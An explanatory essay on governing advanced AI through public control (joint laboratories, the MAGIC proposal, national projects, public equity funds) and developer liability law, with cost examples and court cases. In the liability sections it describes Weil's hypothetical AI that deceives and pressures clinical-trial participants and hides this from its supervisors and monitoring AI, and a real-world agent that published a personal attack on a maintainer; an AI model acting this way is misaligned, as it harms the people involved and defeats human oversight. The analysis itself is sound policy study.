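Countries that cooperate can also make it expensive to stay out. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, agreed to stop trading those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Every UN member eventually joined. The chemicals had millions of users but came from few factories, and customs officers could test shipments for them. Advanced AI chips come from even fewer factories, so a similar rule could work for the race between AI developers. Such a rule would be much harder to apply to an insurance policy sold from abroad, because customs officers can't test whether a person made the decisions behind it.

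## Public control of general-purpose AI

Treaties and safety rules leave private companies in charge of building AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that these companies will ever fully account for the risks they create, so they think direct public control of general-purpose AI "may eventually be necessary". As an example, they suggest that countries develop advanced AI together in a single project like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They expect this to make an arms race less likely.

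The proposal is only four sentences long and does not specify who would run the project, who could use its AI, or whether everyone else would have to stop building their own. Later proposals for public control differ on all three points.

### Five designs

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. It has never had a legal monopoly. Fermilab, near Chicago, competed with it for decades and closed its largest collider only in 2011. CERN has the most powerful collider today because nobody else was willing to pay for a bigger one. Unlike particle physics, AI has paying customers, so a joint AI laboratory couldn't expect its rivals to give up for lack of money.

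Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed that countries set up a joint AI laboratory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A treaty would allow only MAGIC to train models with more than a set amount of computing, for which they suggested 10²⁴ operations. Member states would make cloud companies refuse jobs above this limit, check each other's enforcement, and stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed outside. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same plan and adds that MAGIC should help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

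MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The staff would work on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. All member states would share the benefits, but only a few vetted researchers would see the most advanced work. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to this.

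In a national project, one government takes control of its own country's leading AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe how the United States could do this by nationalising its developers, starting its own laboratory, or forming a partnership with companies. They compare such a project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost about half a percent of GDP in their peak years. That share is now roughly $150 billion, less than half of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent on buildings and equipment in 2025. The government would probably find it easier to take over the companies' data centres than to build more of its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a wider, American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

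A government can also own all or part of the existing companies and leave them running, or it can offer a public alternative. In September 2025, for example, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that anyone can download. Its training took more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been illegal under MAGIC's limit.

| Design | Who decides | Who may use the AI | Must rivals stop? |
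|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory on CERN's model | A council of member states | Probably anyone, if it publishes its results as CERN does | No |
| MAGIC | The states that sign the treaty | Vetted staff at first; members share the benefits | Yes, above a limit on computing |
| National project | One government | That government, and whoever it chooses | At home, probably; abroad, only under pressure |
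| State ownership or shares | The government or a public commission, with any other shareholders | Paying customers, as now | No |
| Public alternative | A public agency or universities | Researchers, companies or the general public | No |

### Why a single project has to be exclusive

In the earlier example, two careful developers earned 6 each, but either could earn 8 by rushing while the other was careful. An organisation that owned both would earn 12 if both were careful, 10 if one rushed, and 8 if both did. It would keep both careful, because it gains nothing when one of its laboratories takes customers from the other. A monopoly might still move too fast if its members were impatient for new medicines or economic growth, but it could stop for a year without a competitor overtaking it.

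A public laboratory without a monopoly adds another competitor. Under the harshest assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. The laboratory could refuse to race, but the other two teams would continue, so the race would not end. There is still a good reason to build such a laboratory, because it might do valuable safety research and give the results away.

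A national project would end the race between domestic companies but probably intensify the race between countries. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, rate the danger of losing control of AI as high under a national project, the same as under the current approach of leaving companies mostly alone. They think a national project would make misuse less likely, because it would keep the best models away from criminals, but would make war and lasting authoritarian rule more likely. These ratings are their own judgements, but the one for loss of control follows from competitive pressure, since a government racing China has as much reason to skip tests as a company racing Google.

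The one advantage they see in centralisation is that a government with a single project has fewer developers to persuade if it decides to stop. They also ask whether a secure, closely monitored laboratory like CERN could safely keep working during a worldwide halt. This arrangement would be close to MAGIC, except that the halt would come first.

MAGIC would end the race only while its monopoly lasted. Under the assumptions used earlier for inspections, about 320 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three months. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations in late 2023 needs about 6 × 10²² today, which 20 chips could complete in three months. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improve. But each reduction would outlaw more ordinary research, and 20 chips would be far harder for an inspector to find than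 32,000.

MAGIC could therefore probably keep control of the most powerful models for longer than it could stop older capabilities from spreading. That may be enough to prevent a sudden catastrophe, but it helps less against gradual automation, because an insurer doesn't need the world's best model to replace its claims staff. Businesses also already use many models above the treaty's limit, including some that anyone can download, and the treaty would come too late for these.

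### What governments have done

No group of governments has set up a joint laboratory to build frontier AI. The European Union has come closest, at least in name. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI", according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. That November the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) had described as a "CERN for AI". RAISE is a virtual institute that coordinates computing, data, researchers and funding across the member states. In June 2026 it was still in its pilot phase and seeking scientific advisers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026).

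RAISE's budget is also much smaller than a frontier laboratory would need. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches RAISE to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* reports €107 million for the institute and €600 million for time on large AI data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* estimates that a real CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The two RAISE sums total about 2 percent of that.

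In the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel criticises the European Commission's strategy for trying "to do too many things at once". He thinks Europe should choose between giving academics more computing power, funding ambitious outside projects, and building a frontier laboratory with its own staff. The think tank's preferred laboratory would, like CERN, have member states and no monopoly. It would compete with American and Chinese developers without requiring them to stop.

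A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in November 2024. Congress hasn't created one. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data for use with AI. It works with private developers instead of replacing them.

American politicians have shown more interest in public ownership of shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says the public would own the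 shares through a fund worth about $7 trillion. The President would nominate the fund's seven managers from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. At first the fund would pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per person.

The bill could in theory slow the race between American developers without merging them. A fund that owned half of each company in the earlier example would earn 6 if both were careful, 5 if one rushed and 4 if both did, so it would want both to be careful. However, its influence would be indirect, because shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers but don't normally vote on when to release a model. The fund would also have no shares in Chinese developers.

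Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a much milder plan, in which each leading company would give 5 percent of its equity to American public funds, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. On Sanders's valuation, a 5 percent stake would pay each person about $100 a year and give the public very little control. The government likewise gained little control when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, because it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

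Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public shareholders as insurance against regulation. This is plausible, because a government that owns shares loses money when it blocks a profitable model. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, answer critics by pointing to the civic benefits of public stakes. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, rejects public stakes and would rather have the state act as a referee than as the main player. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further and calls for full public ownership. No proposal for a public stake had become law by late 2026. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, points out that some public pension funds are likely to profit from AI shares long before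 any such proposal becomes law.

### Power in fewer hands

Hendrycks and colleagues give a strong argument against public control in their own chapter on malicious use. They warn that governments might respond to the threat of terrorism by restricting AI to a trusted few, who could then use it to make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always needed many people to watch and police everyone else, but with AI they would need far fewer. Many dictatorships have also fallen when the dictator died, and AI could keep the regime running through the succession.

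A government already has an army and a police force. If it also owns the best AI, no separate company can refuse to help it spy on its opponents. Leaving AI with private companies also concentrates power, and voters can't remove a chief executive. Sanders makes this argument when he objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of AI.

The danger is greatest in a national project, where one government controls everything. It is smaller in a joint laboratory, especially if several governments have to approve each important use. The United States and China could, for example, each hold part of a digital key, so that neither could run the most powerful model alone. But either could also block its use in an emergency. Sanders's commission falls in between. The bipartisan list limits the President's choice, but the commission wouldn't be independent for long if a president could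 dismiss its members at will.

### Disasters without competitors

Public laboratories have accidents too, even without commercial pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two Soviet disasters as examples. Poor maintenance and a failure to follow procedures caused the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without it. At Chernobyl in 1986, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test of the reactor's cooling system. The test was delayed until the night shift because the regional grid needed the plant's electricity that afternoon, so the plant was under pressure to produce even though it had no competitor.

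These cases show that a laboratory without competitors can still be unsafe, but a monopoly could be an improvement without being perfectly safe. Suppose five private developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then 9.6 percent, so a single public laboratory could be more than four times as dangerous as any one of them and still be safer than all five together. These numbers are invented, and a state laboratory might be more dangerous than that, but its risk has to be compared with that of the whole industry.

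Secrecy seems a more specific worry. Soviet designers had known since 1983 that inserting Chernobyl's type of control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but nobody had properly warned the operators. CERN was more open about its worst recent accident. In September 2008, days after its new collider started up, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that shut the machine down for more than a year. CERN published an analysis in October.

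MAGIC would have an international membership like CERN's but much more secrecy, with isolated teams and strict non-disclosure agreements. Hausenloy and colleagues want this secrecy because a method that makes small models safer might also make large ones more powerful if it leaked. Secrecy doesn't always lead to accidents. The United States Navy, for example, has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. But a secret laboratory would still need inspectors who don't answer to its managers. Such inspectors are easier to imagine in a project with several member states than in one where one government both builds and inspects the AI.

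### Depending on a state that needs people less

Kulveit and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a competent and well-meaning public owner. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army and police, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and produced most of the revenue. Suppose the government then used its AI income to support everyone who had lost a job. Public ownership would protect these people from the owners of AI companies, but only by making them rely more on a state that no longer depended on them.

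Their main evidence is that citizens tend to have less influence over their governments in "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Sanders's office instead cites Norway and Alaska, which have shared their oil wealth widely and remain democratic.

Neither Norway nor Alaska is a full test. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its fund pays for only about a quarter of government spending, so the state still needs people who work and pay taxes. Alaska is a more direct example of dependence on a public dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the annual payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his power to do so. The cut helped make him unpopular, and he dropped out of the next election. Alaskans had no legal claim to the money, but they still had votes that counted, and most had jobs.

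The Sanders dividend of $1,000 a year wouldn't make anyone dependent on the state, but his office hopes the fund could eventually help guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. Paying each American $20,000 a year at the same 5 percent rate would take a fund nearly 20 times as large, and the objection about dependence on the state would then be serious.

If AI did nearly all the work and companies owned it, people without jobs would still depend on the state to support them by taxing those companies. Automation causes most of this dependence, whoever owns the machines. Public ownership adds a further danger, because the government would control the AI itself as well as the income from it. Keeping the shares in an independent fund while others run the models would reduce this danger, but it would also give the public less control over how companies use AI.

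### What a public owner could do about automation

Public ownership of AI doesn't by itself change a private employer's reasons to automate. In the earlier example, each insurer gained 2 by replacing its claims staff, and it would gain the same 2 with a public laboratory's model at the same price. If a private developer's profit margin costs the insurer 1, a public laboratory that sells at cost would raise the gain to 3. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that MAGIC's later systems could automate a large fraction of the work people now do. They propose to share the proceeds fairly among member states, but they don't propose to slow the automation.

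A public owner could affect the insurer's choice by charging more. A surcharge above 2 would make it cheaper to keep the staff, as long as the insurer couldn't buy a similar model elsewhere. This would work for an exclusive laboratory but not for a public alternative, whose customers would leave. The surcharge would also be indiscriminate, since a hospital that used the same model to check its doctors' diagnoses would pay it too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and using some of the money to subsidise human work, which wouldn't require public ownership.

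The owner could also restrict access. MAGIC would start with AI for specific scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and release the results once it had checked that they were safe. Its members could decide to stop there and never offer a general-purpose replacement for office workers. This is probably the most direct way for public control to slow gradual automation, but it leaves a large gap because MAGIC would leave narrow models alone. Hausenloy and colleagues give fraud detection as one example of such a model, and it is a substantial part of handling insurance claims. They assumed that people could supervise narrow models adequately, but the evidence on human oversight makes this doubtful.

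The third power is to set conditions of use, such as requiring an insurer to have a person decide every disputed claim. Licences could impose the same conditions on private developers. But a public monopoly doesn't need the insurer's business, so it has less reason than a private developer to ignore violations, though it would find them just as hard to detect.

Whether a public owner would use these powers depends partly on who gets the money. Sweden's state-owned alcohol shops have a monopoly on most retail sales, which the state uses to limit drinking through short opening hours and no special offers. American state lotteries are also public monopolies, but they advertise heavily because state budgets rely on the revenue. The Sanders fund would have a mandate more like that of the Swedish shops, but its finances would be closer to a lottery's. If its managers made AI more expensive to protect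 jobs in insurance, they might have to justify a lower dividend to 340 million people.

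## Liability of developers for harm

Liability leaves AI in private hands and makes companies pay for the damage it does. Nobody has to approve a model in advance or decide which uses to allow. Each company chooses how much care to take, knowing it will have to pay for any damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be liable for harm caused by their general-purpose models. People can adapt such a model to harmful ends, and the model can also fail to do what its user wanted. In both cases the developer may be best placed to reduce the risk, since it has more control over the system than a customer such as a hospital, which can't retrain a model it buys.

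Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month and causes an average of $2 of damage a month to people other than the customer. If the developer is liable, its insurer charges about $2 and the price rises to $22. A competitor whose chatbot causes 50 cents of damage can sell for $20.50. The careful company lost customers in the earlier example of the developer race, but here it has the lower price, provided that insurers can tell that its product does less damage, which may take a while. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance contracts, has written optional wording, available from January 2026, that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

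Hendrycks and colleagues offer strict liability only as an example. They say any liability system should cover harm that companies could have averted through more careful development, testing or standards. This demands less than strict liability, which also covers harm that no amount of care would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues likewise limit liability to harm that developers and owners can reasonably foresee and prevent, but they include harm that foreseeably follows from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that nobody had predicted what the model did.

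### What an injured person has to prove

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, but the other requirements still apply.

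Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 test of reasonable care, it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a company would earn $3.5 million from a model that has a 5 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident. Extra tests costing $3 million would cut the chance to 1 percent. The tests would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so skipping them would be negligent.

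Under negligence law, the company has met its duty once it has run the tests. It releases the model and keeps $0.5 million, while outsiders bear the remaining $1 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company would bear that $1 million too, so it would shelve the model or look for a cheaper way to make it safe. Unlike negligence law, strict liability therefore affects whether a company does something as well as how carefully it does it.

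Courts already apply strict liability to some activities. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and using dynamite. If the tiger bites someone, its owner has to pay however good the cage was. American courts call such activities "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and create a large risk even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks courts or legislatures could put the development of advanced AI in the same class.

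Gabriel Weil's main reason for favoring strict liability is that negligence is hard to prove. In a summary of his research, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he notes that the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, not building the system doesn't count as one. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so the claimant may have no accepted precaution to name.

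Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful inventions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that it would discourage only those whose risks exceed their expected benefits. This holds if the developer collects the benefits, but developers often don't. The shelved model in the example might have saved its users far more than they would have paid for it. Weil would address this with separate subsidies for useful AI. That works in theory, but it depends on the government picking the right projects.

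### Damages for a near miss

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion runs a 0.2 percent risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $300 billion, so its expected liability is only $600 million, or zero if the catastrophe would also destroy the courts.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. He imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants very ill, causing each of them $100,000 of harm.

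Ordinary compensation would come to $10 million. But the company had deployed an AI that was willing to deceive its supervisors, and it could not have known that the deception would be limited to one drug trial. If the jury decides that the deployment carried a 0.2 percent risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe, Weil would add the full expected loss of $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant. The prospect of such awards gives a company a reason to worry about catastrophes whose damages it could never pay.

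The $2 billion award is the right size only if a deployment this dangerous is certain to lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the expected penalty would be $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. As near misses become rarer, the required award approaches a sum that no company can pay.

American law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award would be 200 times the compensation. He acknowledges both problems and thinks legislation is the more likely route.

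The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. Weil points out that a regulator must make the same guess before the system has failed in any informative way. That is fair, but a regulator can revise a bad guess the next year, while a jury that is wrong by a factor of ten may bankrupt a company or barely affect it.

Weil also wants a law requiring developers to carry insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models could be. A developer that couldn't get a model insured couldn't deploy it. This would restrain companies whose managers don't believe in the danger, and it would cost them money from the start, before any accident.

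Weil acknowledges that the threat of punitive damages won't influence developers who expect no near misses. They might even learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a large one less likely. Companies could also move to countries with weaker courts unless governments, especially those of the United States and China, agreed to enforce each other's judgments, which he admits may not be feasible.

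Weil also concedes that liability can't address much of the race between developers. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next system causes an accident. Meta's decision contributed to the accident, but no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible. OpenAI would pay, so liability still penalizes a company for cutting corners, but not for pressuring its competitors to do so.

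### The law in December 2026

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have presumed in some cases that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

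The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. The manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The defence could leave a large gap in liability for unpredictable AI.

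The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction of private data. Only individuals can claim, and only for these harms, so a worker who loses a job to AI has no claim, nor does a company whose staff have forgotten how to do their work. The product must also be defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and an AI that handles insurance claims quickly and accurately is not defective.

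Some European politicians want to fill the gap that the withdrawn directive left. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the debate, including over harm during testing, before a system is on sale. The product directive would probably not cover such harm, since a manufacturer isn't liable for a product it never put on the market or into service.

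In the United States, liability for AI comes mainly from each state's general law, and several proposals in Congress would add to it. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would make a developer liable if, for example, the claimant proves ordinary negligence, meaning that the developer "failed to exercise reasonable care" in the design. The version published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would allow class actions.

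In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

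The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, goes further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a rule that Hashim and colleagues call "ambitious". Its sponsors had announced an outline two weeks earlier in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

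The proposal closest to Weil's is a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. A developer that publishes a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

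| Law or proposal | Who pays | What the claimant has to show | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including AI developers | A defect that caused injury or damage to private property or data | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | For example, careless design that caused harm | Senate bill |
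| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to a third party from the developer's AI agent | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | An unintended action by a model against a third party | Discussion draft |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm from a frontier model | Text offered to states |

All of these would give developers more reason to test their models. None fits gradual automation well, because an AI can replace an insurer's claims staff without a defect, an unintended action or a catastrophe.

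### What courts have decided so far

The leading cases have identifiable victims. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had talked with one of its chatbots for months. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and refused at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused the death.

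In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI denied responsibility and said he had broken its terms of use. More families filed similar suits that autumn.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had produced a false statement for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court found, among other things, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be careless, given its efforts to reduce errors and its warnings to users, and that he had suffered no loss. Under a strict liability rule, he would not have needed to show carelessness, but the lack of any loss would still have been an obstacle to his claim.

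A social media case may be the most instructive for slow harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a young woman $6 million. She complained of compulsive use that had built up since childhood rather than a single accident. The law can evidently deal with damage that takes years to develop, but she had suffered a personal injury and could name the companies whose products she had used.

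### A thousand firms and ten cents

In gradual automation, many firms contribute to harm that is spread across many people. Suppose each of 1,000 firms gains $0.5 million by automating and does $1 million of harm to the public. This example assumes for now that a court could measure the harm in money, as with the cost of worse service when the AI fails and nobody can step in. Together the firms gain $500 million and do $1 billion of harm. If the harm falls evenly on 10 million people, each loses $100.

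With full liability, each firm would pay $1 million to gain $0.5 million, so none would automate. In practice, each person has lost only ten cents to each firm, and filing a case in an American federal court costs $405. A person who sued one firm would also have to prove that it had caused part of the loss. Without that firm, the loss would have been $99.90 instead of $100, a difference of 0.1 percent that no expert witness could detect.

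This version favors the claimants, because it assumes that each firm causes a fixed amount of harm. Suppose instead that the harm appears only once 600 firms have automated, because until then enough people elsewhere still know how to do the work. If all 1,000 automate, each firm can truthfully say that the public would have been just as badly off if that firm had not automated.

When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts treat both as causes. But the American Law Institute's current restatement of injury law makes an exception for a party whose negligence contributed only trivially to the harm. A firm that was one of a thousand contributors would have a good chance of qualifying for this exception.

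### Adding the claims together

Class actions exist for harm that is large in total but small for each victim. Ten million people who each lost ten cents to a firm have a joint claim of $1 million. That might not cover the fees of the economists needed to prove the claim, so the class would do better to sue all 1,000 firms together for a total of $1 billion. The class would then have to persuade a judge that the claims have enough in common, even though the firms automated different work at different times.

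Such cases can succeed against AI companies when the law has defined the wrong in advance. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its downloading of pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. American copyright law sets minimum damages for each infringed work, so the authors didn't have to prove what they had lost, but no statute sets minimum damages for the loss of a claims department to automation.

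People harmed by automated decisions can also sue more easily when one company is behind many of those decisions. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. They are suing Workday rather than the many employers that used its software. The claim relies on an existing legal ban on discrimination, however, and could still fail.

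This makes the 2023 proposal look better than it did at first. Suppose the 1,000 firms in the example buy from five developers, with 200 firms to each. Plaintiffs could then sue five developers instead of 1,000 firms, and a claim against one developer would be worth $200 million, enough to pay for lawyers and experts. A developer that lost would have to add $1 million to each customer's price. That is more than the $0.5 million the customer gains, so the firms would stop automating.

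One model bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat frontier developers as manufacturers and allow joint and several liability, under which a claimant can collect the full amount from any one of several responsible parties. The institute's strict liability bill goes further, according to its summary. It would exempt businesses that merely use a model and cancel contracts that make them pay the developer's costs.

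That exemption would protect small businesses from their suppliers' lawyers but give them no new legal reason to be careful. An insurer that keeps a dozen experienced people to check the AI would pay the same higher price as one that keeps none, because the developer can't easily tell them apart. Each developer could also argue that its customers would have gone to one of the other four if it had refused to sell.

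Courts have faced a similar argument from drug companies. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the drug DES, which caused cancer in some of their daughters. Many companies had made identical pills, and decades later the daughters couldn't find out which company had made the ones their mothers took. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let one of the daughters, Judith Sindell, sue a group of manufacturers that together had held a substantial share of the market, with each to pay damages in proportion to its own share.

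In the example, market-share liability would charge each of the 1,000 equal firms 0.1 percent of $1 billion, which is exactly the $1 million of harm it did. But the legal fit is imperfect. One company's pill had probably caused Sindell's cancer, and the only open question was which company had made it. Courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to products that differ from one another, such as guns, and firms that automate differ much more than pills do.

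A government can also sue on behalf of the public for the total harm, so individuals do not have to prove their own small claims. In the 1990s American states sued cigarette makers for the cost of treating smokers, partly on the theory of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The four largest companies settled with 46 states in 1998 for at least $206 billion over 25 years. Later suits over opioid painkillers led to settlements of more than $50 billion with manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies.

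Public nuisance is probably the best legal remedy for a diffuse harm, but judges have begun to restrict it. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson because it thought public nuisance law should not govern the sale of lawful products. The successful suits also had few defendants and plenty of evidence that companies had misled the public. Replacing staff with software is legal and requires no deception, and firms announce it to their shareholders.

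Even if claims could be added together perfectly, the law might not recognise the loss. In 1410 the masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence to 12. The court agreed that they had lost money but held that they had suffered no legal wrong. The principle survives for good reason, since every successful business takes something from its competitors. It also covers most of what people lose in gradual automation. Nobody has a right to have others keep practising a skill, or to have the institutions they depend on remain understandable. Weil similarly concedes that political disinformation is among the harms liability law can't handle.

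### When there is no one to blame

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that in some arrangements of people, companies and AI, nobody can be held to account however hard anyone tries. They list 20 conditions that produce this result, based on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. For example, responsibility may be spread over many teams or along a chain of suppliers, and the system may be impossible to trace or too fast to supervise. Records may deteriorate as developers move on and models change, which matters especially when harm takes years to develop. Competition may also make accountability look like an obstacle to speed.

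Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in a case involving OpenClaw, a free program that lets AI agents act on a user's behalf. One of these agents had offered a change to a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims all liability.

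The count is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because Nguyen and colleagues chose one striking incident and applied their own checklist to it. Several of the conditions also matter less under strict liability. If the law names a person who has to pay, it makes no difference that an AI can't feel remorse or go to prison, or that nobody can explain why it wrote the attack. One of the professionals they interviewed compared AI to a dog, because if a dog bites you, you sue the owner. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this, since they claim only that accountability is impossible while the arrangement lasts, and a new liability rule would change it.

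The conditions about harms with many contributors are harder to remove through legislation. The maintainer had a clear injury but had trouble finding who caused it. In gradual automation, the firms are easy to find, but it is impossible to say which firm caused which part of the damage. Making someone liable by law doesn't help until a court can determine what harm they must pay for.

### A tax instead of a lawsuit

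In the example, a tax of $1 million on each firm that automates would have the same effect as full liability. Any tax above $0.5 million would be enough. The government wouldn't need a victim, proof of causation or a wrongful act, and it could collect the money in the first year, before the damage was done.

Weil prefers a tax for climate change because the harm added by each tonne of carbon dioxide is fairly well known, while tracing a particular flood to a particular power station is extremely difficult. He prefers liability for AI because he expects that no one can say in advance how much danger a developer's decision adds, but that people can usually trace harm to a specific system after it occurs.

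This is a good argument for the accidents Weil has in mind. By his own test, though, gradual automation is closer to climate change, because its harm is diffuse and hard to trace. A carbon tax is workable because inspectors can measure emissions, but gradual automation has no comparable quantity to tax. Job cuts are a poor substitute, since firms also cut jobs for other reasons, and a tax on AI spending would be as indiscriminate as a public laboratory's surcharge.

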